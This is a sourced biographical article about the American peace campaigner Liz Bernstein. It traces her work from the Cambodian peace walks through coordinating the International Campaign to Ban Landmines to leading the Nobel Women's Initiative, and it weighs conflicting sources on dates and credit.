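# Liz Bernstein: from the landmine ban campaign to the Nobel Women's Initiative

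## Cambodia and the start of the landmine campaign

Elizabeth (Liz) Bernstein is an American peace campaigner. She coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, in the years after governments signed a treaty against antipersonnel landmines in 1997. She then became the founding executive director of the Nobel Women's Initiative (NWI), which six women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize set up in 2006 to support women's peace and rights groups.

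Before working for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and the Nobel Women's Initiative (NWI), Bernstein spent ten years in Thailand and Cambodia. The Canadian Council for International Co-operation, an association of aid groups that gave her an award in 2019, dates this period from 1986 to 1996. She became the ICBL's coordinator in 1998 and left the NWI at the end of 2020. Sources disagree about when she left the ICBL. The Council gives 2004, but according to Bernstein (2007), an interview with the Catholic magazine *America*, she stayed until she moved to the NWI in 2006.

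### Teaching in the border camps

In that interview, Bernstein briefly mentions that she was an activist student at the University of Wisconsin and already cared about questions of peace and violence. In the 1980s she went to the Thai-Cambodian border, where she taught English and French in refugee camps.

Aid work there was hard to keep out of the war. Four factions were fighting over Cambodia: the government in Phnom Penh; the Khmer Rouge, whom a Vietnamese invasion had driven from power in 1979; and two non-communist resistance groups, one royalist and one republican. *Locating the Transnational in Cambodia's Dhammayātrā* (Poethig, 2004) recounts that foreign staff at the Site II camp disagreed sharply about whether their help was sustaining the resistance armies. One of them was Bob Maat, a Jesuit brother who had worked on the border since 1980. At peace talks in Jakarta in 1988, Maat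 met Maha Ghosananda, a Cambodian monk living in exile, who thanked him for his efforts and then asked why he helped only one faction. In response, Maat started the Coalition for Peace and Reconciliation (CPR).

Accounts differ on who founded the coalition with Maat. Bernstein says she did, and the Council's biography also calls her a co-founder. Poethig names Maat and another monk, Yos Hut Khemacaro, and says Bernstein joined them soon afterwards "as a major organizer". Poethig's account relies on conversations with Maat, and the Council may have repeated Bernstein's, so neither is independent. The difference is probably small, since Bernstein was one of the people running the coalition by the time it did its best-known work.

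That work began with the aid workers. CPR offered them neutral ground, with speakers, videos and a monthly discussion, so that a network would exist when there was something to campaign for. It also passed information between the camps and the interior of Cambodia and arranged training in nonviolence. Bernstein and Moser write in *Washing Away the Blood* that propaganda in the camps called the refugees the only true Khmer left, while propaganda inside the country called everyone in the camps Khmer Rouge. In October 1991 the factions signed a peace agreement in Paris that provided for elections under the United Nations and for some 300,000 refugees to go home, where they would live alongside the people who had stayed.

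### The peace walks

Maat wondered aloud about a peace walk across Cambodia. Bernstein and Yeshua Moser, an American working with Nonviolence International in Bangkok, invited Maha Ghosananda to take part. He ended up leading it because a senior monk in Phnom Penh who had backed the idea withdrew and others declined. The walk was called the Dhammayietra, roughly "walk for righteousness". Two days before the start, neither Thailand nor Cambodia had issued permits to cross the border. Permission came at the last moment, and on 12 April 1992 more than a hundred refugees and foreign supporters walked into Cambodia. Over a thousand people were walking when they reached Phnom Penh a month later. According to Bernstein and Moser, almost every walker from the camps found relatives along the way, some after twenty years apart.

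The second walk, in May 1993, was meant to calm the country before the election. Bernstein, Maat and Moser (1993) report in *Journey through gunfire for peace* that, on the eve of departure, a gun battle broke out around the temple where the walkers were staying. It wounded three of them, and a grenade landed in a room of 200 people but did not explode. The walkers still set out the next day.

On 24 April 1994, more than 800 people left the city of Battambang for Pailin, a town the Khmer Rouge had just recaptured. Bernstein (1994) gives a fairly candid account of the walk in *Peace walks through Cambodia*. Fighting forced the walkers back, and the leaders looked for a route away from it. One of them asked a government soldier to show them the mine-free path through a forest. He came along in uniform, and other soldiers, who were armed, moved in and out of the line. The walkers then met a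 Khmer Rouge unit, and the crossfire killed a monk and a nun.

*Killings fail to halt peace marchers* (Livingston, 1994) reports that the Khmer Rouge took six foreigners and three Cambodians into the forest. Bernstein was among them. According to *Portraits from Cambodia* (Moon, 1995), when a soldier asked if she was frightened, she replied, "I'm not afraid of you, I'm afraid of the mines." There was no path, so she walked in his footsteps. A commander apologised for the monk's death, said his men would not have fired if there had been no soldiers in the column, and let the group go. Moon writes that the group was held for a day, but another captive told Livingston it was four hours, which fits Bernstein's own timings better.

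Afterwards Bernstein told Moon that the purpose of the walk had been to meet the Khmer Rouge, but the walkers had been running away from them from the start. In a review that she reported in her article, the steering committee conceded that the walkers had often acted "more by fear than compassion". The organisers then barred soldiers from accompanying the walk, made the nonviolence training longer and stricter, had every walker sign a pledge, and divided the column into groups of twenty, each with a leader.

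Bernstein helped to start the walks, walked in them and wrote about them for readers abroad. Poethig credits her and Maat with bringing in the support of aid organisations, and foreigners generally with providing the languages and accounting that donors expected. But the most active committee members whom Poethig lists for 1993 to 1995 are all Cambodian, and by 1995 Cambodians were the main architects of the walks. Poethig concludes that the walks brought no significant political change but trained a generation of peace activists. The walks continued after the foreigners' involvement ended, and volunteers were still holding them in 2012, when a writer for the Berkley Center joined one (*The Dhammayietra Sharing Stories of Hardship and Hope Part 2*).

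Walkers in 1994 had mine-awareness lessons beforehand, and the organisers could not dig latrines beside the road because of the mines. On the fourth walk, which crossed the whole country in 1995, participants collected 20,000 signatures for the ICBL.

### Why a ban, and why Cambodia

An antipersonnel landmine is an explosive device, usually buried, that goes off when a person steps on or comes near it. It often destroys a leg. In Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*, the orthopaedic surgeon James Cobey describes removing toe bones from patients' eyes, because the blast had turned the foot into shrapnel. Some types of mine throw fragments into the chest and eyes when someone catches a tripwire. Unlike a rifle or a shell, a mine fires without anyone deciding when. It stays live after the war and injures whoever comes by, often a farmer or a child.

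Cobey went to Cambodia in March 1991 with a team from Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights. He counted the mine injuries in about two years of surgical logbooks and scaled up using estimates of the number of hospitals and the size of the population. He calculated that one Cambodian in every 236 had stepped on a mine and reached a hospital, a rough estimate that leaves out everybody who died in the field. The team's report, Human Rights Watch's *The Coward's War* (1991), documented that all the warring factions used mines, and it drew international attention just as displaced people were preparing to return to mined land.

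The report also found that existing law had failed. A 1980 agreement, the Convention on Conventional Weapons, regulated mines without banning them. It left commanders to judge during battle whether the rules applied. It also covered only wars between states, although most mine-laying happened in civil wars. Aid groups working in mined countries concluded that better rules would not help and that mines had to be banned.

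In October 1992 six organisations issued a joint call for an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of antipersonnel landmines, and for more money for clearance and for victims. They were Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Three of the six had a direct tie to the 1991 trip, including the Mines Advisory Group, whose founder, Rae McGrath, had gone along. The six became the steering committee of the ICBL, and Jody Williams, an American activist, became its coordinator. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, stresses that the campaign had no secretariat or central office. Members met to agree on strategy, and each national campaign then did whatever suited its country.

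### The Cambodia Campaign

Cambodia's national campaign took shape in 1994. Denise Coghlan, a Catholic nun who directed the Jesuit Refugee Service there, recalls in the organisation's *Cambodia* (2011) that it met in Phnom Penh with the Red Cross, Handicap International, the Mines Advisory Group and the NGO Forum, an umbrella body for aid groups. She says CPR and the Buddhist monks "became very involved". The campaign's own history in *Ambassadors Before They Knew It*, by Cole, Mullen and colleagues, lists the Dhammayietra movement among the founding members. These accounts support Bernstein's statement that she and Maat "helped found" the Cambodia Campaign, though they were not its only founders.

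The campaign's founding text was a letter by four amputees, former soldiers of rival armies, who asked the world to stop making and laying mines and to pay for clearing them. King Norodom Sihanouk and both of Cambodia's prime ministers signed the petition. In June 1995 the campaign hosted a conference in Phnom Penh with 400 participants from more than 40 countries, and new national campaigns followed in ten of them, including Canada, Norway and South Africa. Cambodia was particularly useful to the ICBL because it had evidence and survivors who could speak for themselves in front of diplomats.

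They did so that autumn in Vienna, where governments met to review the 1980 convention. Bernstein and Coghlan both attended, and campaigners handed over 1.7 million signatures from 53 countries. The governments could not agree on new rules for landmines and postponed the question to further meetings the next year. Myers interviewed Bernstein and Coghlan afterwards for *NGOs continue anti land mine campaign* (1995), the fullest record of what Bernstein thought and did about mines before 1998. Bernstein saw some use in the failure to agree, because the old consensus that mines were an acceptable weapon had broken.

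Much of the interview concerns "smart" mines, which have a battery and are supposed to blow themselves up after a set time. The United States wanted countries to convert their stocks to these, and Australia supported something similar. Bernstein objected partly because the failure rates were in dispute. A delegate from India asked whether anyone would let their children play in a minefield that had supposedly just destroyed itself. Bernstein also objected that only a few countries had the technology and that they would gain a market. This is a campaigner's inference about motive, and Coghlan was more generous, suggesting that the Australians thought a ban impossible and wanted to limit the harm.

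Bernstein also described how the European Commission hired a British company, Hunting Technical Services, to manage a food-for-work programme in Cambodia. Campaigners found that a sister company produced landmines and held a press conference about it, and the contract was cancelled. She describes this as the campaign's work and does not take personal credit for it.

### The treaty and the prize

The talks resumed in Geneva in 1996 and again produced no ban. A few governments that wanted a ban began to meet separately with the campaigners. Cole and colleagues write that four governments took part and name four campaigners: Williams, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, David Atwood and Bernstein. Their book is a friendly source and gets some dates wrong, but they had no obvious reason to add her name. These meetings are Bernstein's closest connection to the origins of the treaty. Williams writes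 that by the third meeting, on 3 May 1996, Canada had offered to host a conference of like-minded states.

At that conference, in Ottawa in October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, unexpectedly invited governments to return within about a year to sign a ban. Austria wrote the draft. Because the negotiations took place outside the United Nations and did not require consensus, no single country could block them. In September 1997, 89 countries completed the text in Oslo, and 122 signed it in Ottawa on 3 December.

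The Mine Ban Treaty bars the countries legally bound by it, called States Parties, from ever using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel landmines. Each must destroy its stocks within four years of the treaty taking effect for it, and clear the mined land under its control within ten. Those able to must also help care for victims. In a December 1997 speech, included in RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence*, Williams listed the ICBL's remaining objections: countries may keep some mines for training, the treaty does not directly bind rebel groups, and the language on victims is weak.

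Some deminers thought the campaign was misdirected. Guy Willoughby, director of the British demining group Halo Trust, told Grainger (1997), in *Anti-mine bid a 'waste of money', says Halo*, that no army would ever give up landmines. That was too sweeping, since Belgium had already outlawed them in 1995, but the United States, Russia and China all stayed outside the treaty. Campaigners replied that a ban could influence countries that had not joined. Emma Leslie of the Cambodia Campaign told Moorthy (1997), in *Mine ban hailed in Cambodia*, that the treaty's text was starting to stigmatize mines.

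The 1997 Nobel Peace Prize went jointly to the ICBL and Williams. Tun Channareth, one of the four Cambodian amputees who had written the letter, accepted the campaign's share in Oslo on 10 December. Bernstein belonged to the ICBL but is not herself a laureate. In the 2007 interview, she claims no part in writing the treaty. Her account goes straight from the Cambodia Campaign to working with Williams, and then to 1998, when Williams stepped down as coordinator and Bernstein took over. By then the treaty had been signed but was not yet in force.

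## Coordinating the landmine campaign after the treaty

By 1998 the ICBL had the treaty it had campaigned for and a share of a Nobel Prize, and it was not obvious that it still needed to exist. In *Monitoring Results*, Mary Wareham and Stephen Goose (2001) recall that many people expected the coalition to disappear, and that a few hoped it would. Both worked for Human Rights Watch and were leading figures in the campaign, so they had some reason to emphasise these doubts. But the doubts were reasonable, because landmines were one issue among many for most of the member organisations.

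A government that signs a treaty declares only that it intends to join. Its obligations begin when it ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. The landmine treaty needed forty ratifications to take effect, and by the end of 1997 it had three.

The main record of the campaign's work after the treaty is the chapter the ICBL wrote about itself in each annual Landmine Monitor report. The ICBL described its activities in great detail but seldom named the person responsible, so Bernstein's role is much harder to determine than the campaign's.

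### A large coalition with a small staff

The ICBL described itself as a coalition of more than 1,400 organisations in some 90 countries. Bernstein used the first figure in an October 1999 letter to Landmine Monitor researchers, which Rutherford (2000) cites in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*. The campaign was still using both figures in 2005, so they were probably round estimates rather than yearly counts.

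Representatives of the campaign's member organisations met roughly every two years to set its strategy. Between meetings, a committee of members, usually thirteen organisations, oversaw the campaign. It included national campaigns from heavily mined countries such as Afghanistan, Cambodia and Colombia, and large agencies such as Handicap International and Human Rights Watch. Working groups of members led work on particular subjects, including legal questions about the treaty, mine clearance, help for victims and the use of mines by rebel groups.

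The campaign's paid staff was small. In 2000, Human Rights Watch listed four posts: the coordinator, someone to deal with governments, a webmaster, and the director of a resource centre that had just moved from Oslo to Sana'a in Yemen. The staff grew to seven in 2001. For 2002, the ICBL's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* lists Bernstein as coordinator and six colleagues, spread over three continents.

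A coordinator in this position could not give orders. *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons, 2000) summarises a September 2000 talk in which Williams, who had become an ambassador for the campaign, discussed this difficulty. The bigger members cared about landmines, but many other causes competed for their time. To hold their attention, Williams said, the campaign kept up pressure on every government so that the issue stayed in the news, and planned ahead so that members always had a road map to follow.

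The documents name Bernstein in connection with only a few parts of this work. According to the ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2002* (2002), she and the webmaster trained staff and campaigners to use the internet for advocacy. She also took part in private planning sessions with the governments that ran the treaty's committees. She and Williams visited Myanmar in February 2003, according to an extract from Landmine Monitor on the website Land Portal. That December they went to Cyprus for the start of its stockpile destruction, and to Rome to tell a meeting of Nobel peace laureates what the campaign had learned. Her last recorded task was to lead the review of what the ICBL should become after 2004, which ended with the abolition of her own post.

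### Pressing governments to join

The treaty got its fortieth ratification in September 1998 and took effect on 1 March 1999. The ICBL believed no major multilateral treaty had ever done so faster. Much of this early rush came from governments that had already promised to join, so Bernstein, who became coordinator during 1998, should not be credited with it. The numbers below, from the ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2005* (2005), include countries that had not signed the treaty but later joined in a single step, called accession.

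| Year | Countries joining | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 (December only) | 3 | 3 |
| 1998 | 55 | 58 |
| 1999 | 32 | 90 |
| 2000 | 19 | 109 |
| 2001 | 13 | 122 |
| 2002 | 8 | 130 |
| 2003 | 11 | 141 |
| 2004 | 3 | 144 |

In May 1999, members of the ICBL met in Maputo, Mozambique, right after the first annual meeting of the States Parties. They decided to concentrate on the former Soviet republics, the Middle East and North Africa, and added the United States as a key target. The staff usually sent national campaigns an "action alert", a message asking them to write to or visit a particular government. The ICBL sent these alerts before treaty anniversaries and annual meetings, along with its own letters to heads of state.

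Governments seem to have treated the treaty's annual meetings as deadlines. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2001* (2001) counts thirteen countries that joined in the three months before the September 2000 meeting, about two-thirds of the year's total. Six of them joined in the final week. For the next meeting, in Managua, the campaign set a target of 120 ratifications and reached it on 10 September 2001, when Chile ratified. It is harder to say how much of this was the campaign's doing, because Canada was coordinating a group of governments that pressed the same countries at the same time.

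Regional meetings gave campaigners another way to create deadlines. Starting in October 2000, the ICBL held ten of them, from Yalta to Kathmandu. Each combined a session for Landmine Monitor researchers with a day of campaign planning and training. In Buenos Aires, campaigners challenged governments in the Americas to finish ratifying the treaty, destroy their mine stocks and submit overdue reports before the Managua meeting. The Argentine and Canadian officials chairing the Buenos Aires conference then issued these demands as their own "Managua Challenge".

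These meetings also contributed to the 2004 Action Plan, the road map Williams had in mind. National campaigns and working groups sent in proposals by email and fax over six months, and the committee spent two days on the draft in December 2000. Members finished and adopted the plan at their general meeting in Washington on 6 and 7 March 2001, which drew about 160 people from 80 national campaigns. The plan covered the period up to the treaty's first five-year review. It was a practical substitute for central direction in a coalition whose members acted independently, because they could look up what to do by country, region, year or subject.

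The ICBL chose Washington for its general meeting to put pressure on the new Bush administration. It organised a week of protest around the meeting, with a pyramid of shoes, a hockey tournament for amputees and a demonstration outside the White House. American activists held over 300 meetings with their representatives in Congress, and a small delegation saw the secretary of state, Colin Powell. These efforts did not persuade the administration to join the treaty. The Clinton administration had promised to join by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives to the mines, but the Bush administration dropped that goal in February 2004.

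### Inside the treaty's meetings

The governments that wrote the treaty gave it no secretariat because they preferred to spend the money on clearing mines. Members instead ran the treaty through an annual meeting and committees that met in Geneva twice a year. This left room for the ICBL, which helped plan the agendas, suggested speakers and attended the monthly meetings of the countries chairing the committees. Susan Walker, its officer in Geneva, did most of the day-to-day work.

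At the annual meetings, campaigners gathered every morning to divide up tasks, then went to see delegations one by one. In Geneva in 2000, they met more than sixty governments. A year later, 97 campaigners reached Managua, although the meeting opened a week after the 11 September attacks.

Goose, who chaired the working group on the treaty, led the delegations in Managua and Bangkok and delivered the campaign's formal statements there. The arguments were often about gaps in the treaty's text: whether a member's soldiers could fight alongside an ally that was laying mines, whether the ban covered an anti-vehicle mine that explodes when a person disturbs it, and how many mines a country could keep for training. Governments had still not agreed on these points at the review conference in Nairobi at the end of 2004.

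### Landmine Monitor

The treaty has no strong system for verifying compliance. Members must report each year on their stocks, minefields and progress, but governments write these reports themselves. In June 1998 the ICBL therefore set up Landmine Monitor to check them. Wareham and Goose call it the first sustained, systematic attempt by non-governmental organisations to monitor a treaty on disarmament or the laws of war.

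Most of the researchers lived in the countries they covered. They included campaigners, journalists and academics. They worked from government records, hospital files, press reports and interviews, and some surveyed casualties. The ICBL did not send them into active fighting, so information from war zones was secondhand. Editors assembled the findings into a yearly report on every country, including those outside the treaty, in time for the annual meeting. The 2001 edition had 122 researchers in 95 countries and ran to 1,175 pages.

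The work could be risky. In August 2004 police in Bangladesh arrested Rafique Al-Islam, the campaign's representative and researcher there. The ICBL sent out an alert, and several governments intervened. Al-Islam was free within a month, and a court later dropped the charges for lack of evidence.

The campaign used the findings to challenge Turkmenistan, for example, over the mines it kept. The country announced that it had destroyed more than 1.1 million mines by its deadline in March 2003, but it planned to keep 69,200 more for training. The treaty allows only the minimum number "absolutely necessary", which members understood to mean hundreds or thousands. In the *Statement of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (2003), delivered in Bangkok that September, Goose called the figure unacceptable and probably illegal, and asked other governments to raise it with Turkmenistan. In April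 2004 Turkmenistan invited an ICBL delegation to a base in the Karakum desert to watch it destroy some of the mines it had kept.

Publicity had less effect on Uganda. The 2001 report found strong indications that Ugandan forces, already bound by the treaty, used mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo in June 2000. Uganda denied it and promised to investigate. Two years later Goose complained that Uganda had reported nothing to the other treaty members, and the ICBL could not force it to.

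Outsiders came to rely on the reports. In *ICBL Releases New Annual Landmine Report* (2008), the analyst Tuttle describes them as the treaty's de facto monitoring regime. A United Nations (2004) document for the Nairobi conference cites Landmine Monitor for the decline in mine use. This shows how much governments trusted the figures, but it does not independently verify them. Fourteen member governments and the European Commission paid for the 2003 edition, which created a possible conflict of interest. The reports did criticise member governments, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the researchers left anything out.

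Landmine Monitor was the ICBL's most original work in these years, but Bernstein did not run it. Human Rights Watch was the lead agency, Wareham was the global coordinator and Goose was chief editor of the 2001 report. Bernstein ran the campaign, which supplied many of the researchers and used their findings. The three divided their work similarly in *Banning Landmines*, a 2008 book by campaigners and officials. Wareham wrote the chapter on monitoring, Goose the one on compliance, and Bernstein the one on the campaign itself, titled "Still alive and kicking".

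### How far the ban reached

By late 2004 the treaty's members had destroyed 37.3 million stockpiled mines, according to the ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2004* (2004), and legal trade in the weapon had all but stopped. The number of governments with confirmed use of mines, or compelling evidence of it, fell from fifteen in the 1999 report to four in the 2004 report.

The yearly counts were 15, 12, 13, 14, 9 and 4, so nearly all of that drop came after 2002. By then several wars had ended or paused, and India and Pakistan had stopped mining their border, where they had laid perhaps two million mines in a few months. Wareham and Goose had already acknowledged in 2001 that use was falling partly because there was less fighting. Casualties did not clearly fall. The ICBL estimated 15,000 to 20,000 new casualties a year in both 2000 and 2004.

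The countries with the most mines also stayed out. In 2003 the campaign estimated that China, Russia, the United States, Ukraine, India and Pakistan, none of which had ratified the treaty, held about 90 per cent of the world's stockpile. New members were joining more slowly, partly because the willing countries had joined first. Only two joined between November 2003 and September 2004, despite a special push before Nairobi, which the ICBL called "disturbing".

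Some evidence supports the campaigners' old argument that the treaty would influence countries outside it. The Arms Control Association's ten-year assessment of the treaty, *How Does It Stack Up?*, notes that the United States reportedly laid no antipersonnel mines in Kosovo, Afghanistan or Iraq. It is difficult to know whether stigma or military convenience explains this. Groves and Bromund (2010) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reject the treaty altogether in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*. They argue that it would weaken the defence of South Korea and that the way campaigners and friendly governments made it undermined national sovereignty. The second objection applies directly to the kind of diplomacy Bernstein practised.

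The treaty is still in force in late 2026, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Lithuania and Estonia had joined in 2003 and 2004, while Bernstein was coordinator. Landmine Monitor still appears every year, and *‘Truly Barbaric’* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition put casualties at a five-year high.

### The end of the coordinator's post

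In 2003 the ICBL consulted its members on what it should do once the 2004 Action Plan ran out. At the general meeting in Bangkok that September, members decided to continue the same work but hand more of it to the national campaigns. The campaign's own account in *Landmine Monitor 2004* says the coordinator "skillfully led" this transition. Because the praise comes from her employer, it is weak evidence of how well she did the job, but it does establish that the job was hers.

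The Nairobi conference came first, from 29 November to 3 December 2004, and the women laureates present also held their own meeting there. The ICBL brought more than 350 people. It had commented on every draft of the conference documents, and by its own account governments adopted many of its comments word for word. The governments agreed on a five-year plan but made few firm promises of money.

Around the same time, an advisory board of 21 and a management committee of four replaced the old committee, and the staff shrank from six posts to four. An executive director, Anne Capelle, headed the new structure, which no longer had a coordinator.

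Bernstein stepped down in February 2005, according to a staffing note in *Landmine Monitor 2005*. The Canadian Council's date of 2004 is therefore slightly early, and the 2006 date in her own interview is about a year late. The ICBL's reports for 2004 and 2005 name Williams, Tun Channareth and Song Kosal, a young Cambodian campaigner, as ambassadors, but not Bernstein.

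## Founding and running the Nobel Women's Initiative

The 2004 conference in Nairobi was Bernstein's last big event for the ICBL, and it led to her next job. The campaign had invited Shirin Ebadi, an Iranian lawyer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2003, because she had started an organisation to deal with mines left in Iran after its war with Iraq. Wangari Maathai, a Kenyan environmentalist, had just won the 2004 prize. Bernstein and her colleagues put both women on a public panel about humanitarian, development and disarmament responses to war. Bernstein recalled in 2007 that, over tea before the panel, Ebadi suggested that the women laureates work together to support activists for peace and women's rights.

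*Gratitude to Liz Bernstein for 15 years of leadership* (2021), a farewell message from the Nobel Women's Initiative signed by five laureates, describes Ebadi, Maathai and Jody Williams coming up with the question together. It is unclear whether Bernstein was present. She claims no part in the idea, and the laureates praise her for what she did afterwards.

In 2005 Williams asked the other women laureates about joining, and fundraising began. Bernstein, who had left the ICBL that February, says she started her new post in 2006. But she says "we" when describing how the first money was raised, so she was probably involved before she had the title.

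Twelve women had won the peace prize by then, and seven were alive. Six of them founded the NWI in 2006. Besides Williams, Ebadi and Maathai, the founders were Rigoberta Menchú Tum, a Maya campaigner for indigenous rights from Guatemala, and Betty Williams and Mairead Corrigan Maguire, who shared the 1976 prize for their peace work in Northern Ireland. The seventh, Aung San Suu Kyi, was under house arrest in Burma. She became an honorary member in 2011, according to the Gunda Werner Institute's *Nobel Women's Initiative*, and Leymah Gbowee of Liberia and Tawakkol Karman of Yemen joined in 2012.

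### Laureates and staff

An early notice from the Nobel Women's Initiative listed an office at the University of Houston's college of social work. The organization later had its office in Ottawa and registered as a Canadian not-for-profit corporation. Foundations, governments, private donors and the laureates funded it.

The laureates set the direction. Bernstein said one of the first ideas was that they would take turns choosing a conference theme. They also led the trips, signed the public statements and met officials, and Williams chaired the organisation. The staff trained activists to deal with the press and brought young women to Ottawa for mentoring. They presumably did most of the planning and fundraising too, though the NWI has published little about that.

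The NWI's annual reports for 2014 and 2015 list dozens of events and usually name the laureates involved, but do not mention Bernstein. This reflects how the organisation worked, since a newspaper or foreign ministry would respond much more readily to a Nobel laureate than to an executive director. Her part in any particular event is therefore usually a guess. The most specific thing the laureates wrote about her in 2021 is that she consistently encouraged the use of the arts, direct action and "people-power".

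### Two early cases: Iran and Burma

In 2006 the governments of the United States and Iran were exchanging threats over Iran's nuclear programme. That June the NWI brought six Iranian and six American women to Vienna, the seat of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The women first exchanged experiences. They then met some members of the agency's board, which consists of government representatives, and urged them to seek a nonviolent solution. Bernstein said the group was mixed because most outsiders know little about the daily lives of Iranians, especially Iranian women.

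The Nobel name probably helped a dozen private citizens get this appointment. Bernstein does not claim that the meeting changed any government's position, and it would be hard to show that it did.

The Iranian women went home and joined demonstrations against laws that discriminate against women. The authorities beat and arrested many of the demonstrators, including women who had been in Vienna. Later that summer, the authorities threatened to close Ebadi's human rights centre. Ebadi and others nevertheless started a petition against the same laws, aiming for a million signatures. By the autumn of 2007, about fifty activists had been arrested, some only for collecting signatures.

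Bernstein admired their courage but did not discuss whether the trip had put them in more danger. It may have, because the Iranian government was suspicious of contacts with Americans. In 2007 it charged Haleh Esfandiari, an Iranian-American scholar visiting her mother in Tehran, with espionage. The NWI published a letter supporting Esfandiari in July, and Iran let her leave in September. The letter may have made little difference, because larger human rights groups were also working on Iran.

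Bernstein had a more personal connection to the second case. She and Williams had met Suu Kyi in 2003, during a short period when Burma's military government let her travel and receive visitors. The government arrested her again that May. Colleagues could still pass letters to her for a while, but by 2007 they no longer could.

In January 2007 thirteen laureates, men as well as women, applied for visas to visit her. The Burmese embassy in Washington would not let Williams and Ebadi into the building to hand in their applications. Kim Dae-jung, the former president of South Korea, was refused on the spot, and the others received no answer.

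Bernstein gives two aims for this. One was to keep Burma in the public eye, which a refused visa could do almost as well as a granted one. The other was to win unanimous support in the United Nations Security Council for an American draft resolution urging Burma's government to release its political prisoners and address attacks on civilians. China and Russia vetoed the draft on 12 January.

Bernstein is the main source for both cases, and she was speaking for her employer. She did not say how much press coverage the visa applications got.

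The NWI continued to work on Burma after Suu Kyi's release in 2010, and its position became more awkward. In 2015 twelve laureates called for an end to violence against Muslims and other minorities there. In 2018 the NWI sent a delegation to the Bangladesh border to support Rohingya women who had fled the Burmese army. By then Suu Kyi was leading Burma's civilian government.

### Galway and the later conferences

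The NWI held its first international conference in Galway, Ireland, in May 2007, on women redefining peace in the Middle East. Ebadi had proposed the subject. She wanted the laureates to look at domestic violence, occupation and war as connected, and at how women were responding to them. The organisers chose Ireland because women could speak freely there and learn from the women who had taken part in the Northern Ireland peace process.

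About a hundred women came, half of them from the Middle East. Seven were from Iran and described the repression there. Others belonged to the Parents Circle–Families Forum, an association of more than 500 Israeli and Palestinian families who have lost close relatives to the conflict and promote dialogue between the two sides. There were also sessions on abolishing nuclear weapons and banning cluster bombs.

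The Galway meeting was also an attempt to get these women heard by a wider audience. The website openDemocracy recorded three podcasts there. *Women and conflict in the middle east* (O'Connell, 2007) presented them as an alternative to the reports of "flak-jacketed war correspondents".

Five more conferences followed, one every two years. In 2009 participants from six continents discussed democracy, including women's political representation and violence by the state and in the home, according to the Nobel Women's Initiative. Later conferences covered security, militarism, the protection of women who defend human rights, and feminist resistance. The last one in Bernstein's time was in 2017, judging by the year-by-year list in the Initiative's *Highlights of our Work*. The women who attended already had their own causes and came mainly to exchange experience and make contacts. Unlike the ICBL's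 general meetings, the conferences were not meant to produce a common plan.

### Delegations, programmes and money

Between conferences, the NWI sent delegations to places where women were organising during or after violence. The first went to the Darfur region in 2007. Later ones visited Mexico, Honduras and Guatemala in 2012, Liberia in 2013 and Colombia in 2015. A 2016 delegation attended the Sepur Zarco trial in Guatemala, where a court convicted two former soldiers of holding indigenous women in sexual slavery.

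The staff tried to make further use of delegations after the visits. In 2014 Gbowee led a group to the Democratic Republic of Congo to meet women working against sexual violence. The NWI turned the material into an exhibition, which Gbowee and Karman opened in London that year, around the time of an international summit on sexual violence in war. The NWI and a campaign it supported against wartime rape led a delegation of more than eighty people to the summit. Survivors appeared on CNN, the BBC and Al Jazeera, according to the NWI's *annual report 2014*. In early 2015 the Congolese activist Julienne Lusenge opened the exhibition in Ottawa.

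In 2012 the NWI started a mentorship programme called Sister-to-Sister, which brought a few young activists to Ottawa each year. The three who came in 2014, from Sudan, South Sudan and Guatemala, also went to New York with Williams to meet the UN official responsible for sexual violence in conflict, whom they could hardly have reached alone. In 2019 the NWI added a podcast and a website where journalists can find women who are experts on war and peace. The Nobel Women's Initiative's *InterviewHer* explains that the group set up the website because most of the experts journalists quote are men.

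The Nobel name did not always bring media attention. In late 2015 Williams, Ebadi and Karman travelled through the Balkans and Germany with a group of women to highlight the situation of women refugees. Hanel (2016), writing for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, a yearly gathering of scientists in Germany, noted that only a few German media outlets had reported on the trip because the Nobel Women's Initiative was not yet well known there.

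The NWI was small, and its income was falling midway through Bernstein's time there. These figures, in dollars, come from the summaries in the 2014 report and the NWI's *2015 annual report*.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | 825,786 | 625,550 | 753,151 |
| Foundations | 115,250 | 225,000 | 125,000 |
| Grants | 909,111 | 754,453 | 562,126 |
| Other income | 5,474 | 2,648 | 50,628 |
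| Total revenue | 1,855,621 | 1,607,651 | 1,490,905 |
| Total spending | 1,655,061 | 1,575,824 | 1,298,996 |

Revenue fell by a fifth in two years. Nearly all of the drop was in grants, which probably came mostly from governments, since the supporters named in the reports include the Dutch foreign ministry and Norway's aid agency. Spending on what the NWI called public policy engagement, its main work, fell by almost a third. The organisation nonetheless ended 2015 with larger reserves than it had two years earlier. The reports do not specify whether the amounts are in Canadian or US dollars. For comparison, the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Financial Statements 2024* put revenue at 1.6 million US dollars.

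The summaries have no separate line for money passed on to women's groups. The NWI's support seems to have consisted mainly of publicity, training, contacts and access to officials, which are difficult to value. The annual reports describe what the laureates and staff did but rarely the results. In April 2014, for example, the laureates wrote to President Obama asking him to reject the Keystone XL oil pipeline. He rejected it in 2015, but many much larger organisations had also been pressing for this for years.

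Five staff members and two core consultants resigned together from the Nobel Women's Initiative (NWI) in July 2020, as its *What is behind these changes at the Nobel Women’s Initiative?* acknowledges. The NWI was still producing its podcast and its annual campaign against gender-based violence that year.

### Bernstein's own views

The 2007 interview is the fullest known statement of Bernstein's own views during her years at the NWI, although she often speaks for the laureates in it. No later interview of similar length is known.

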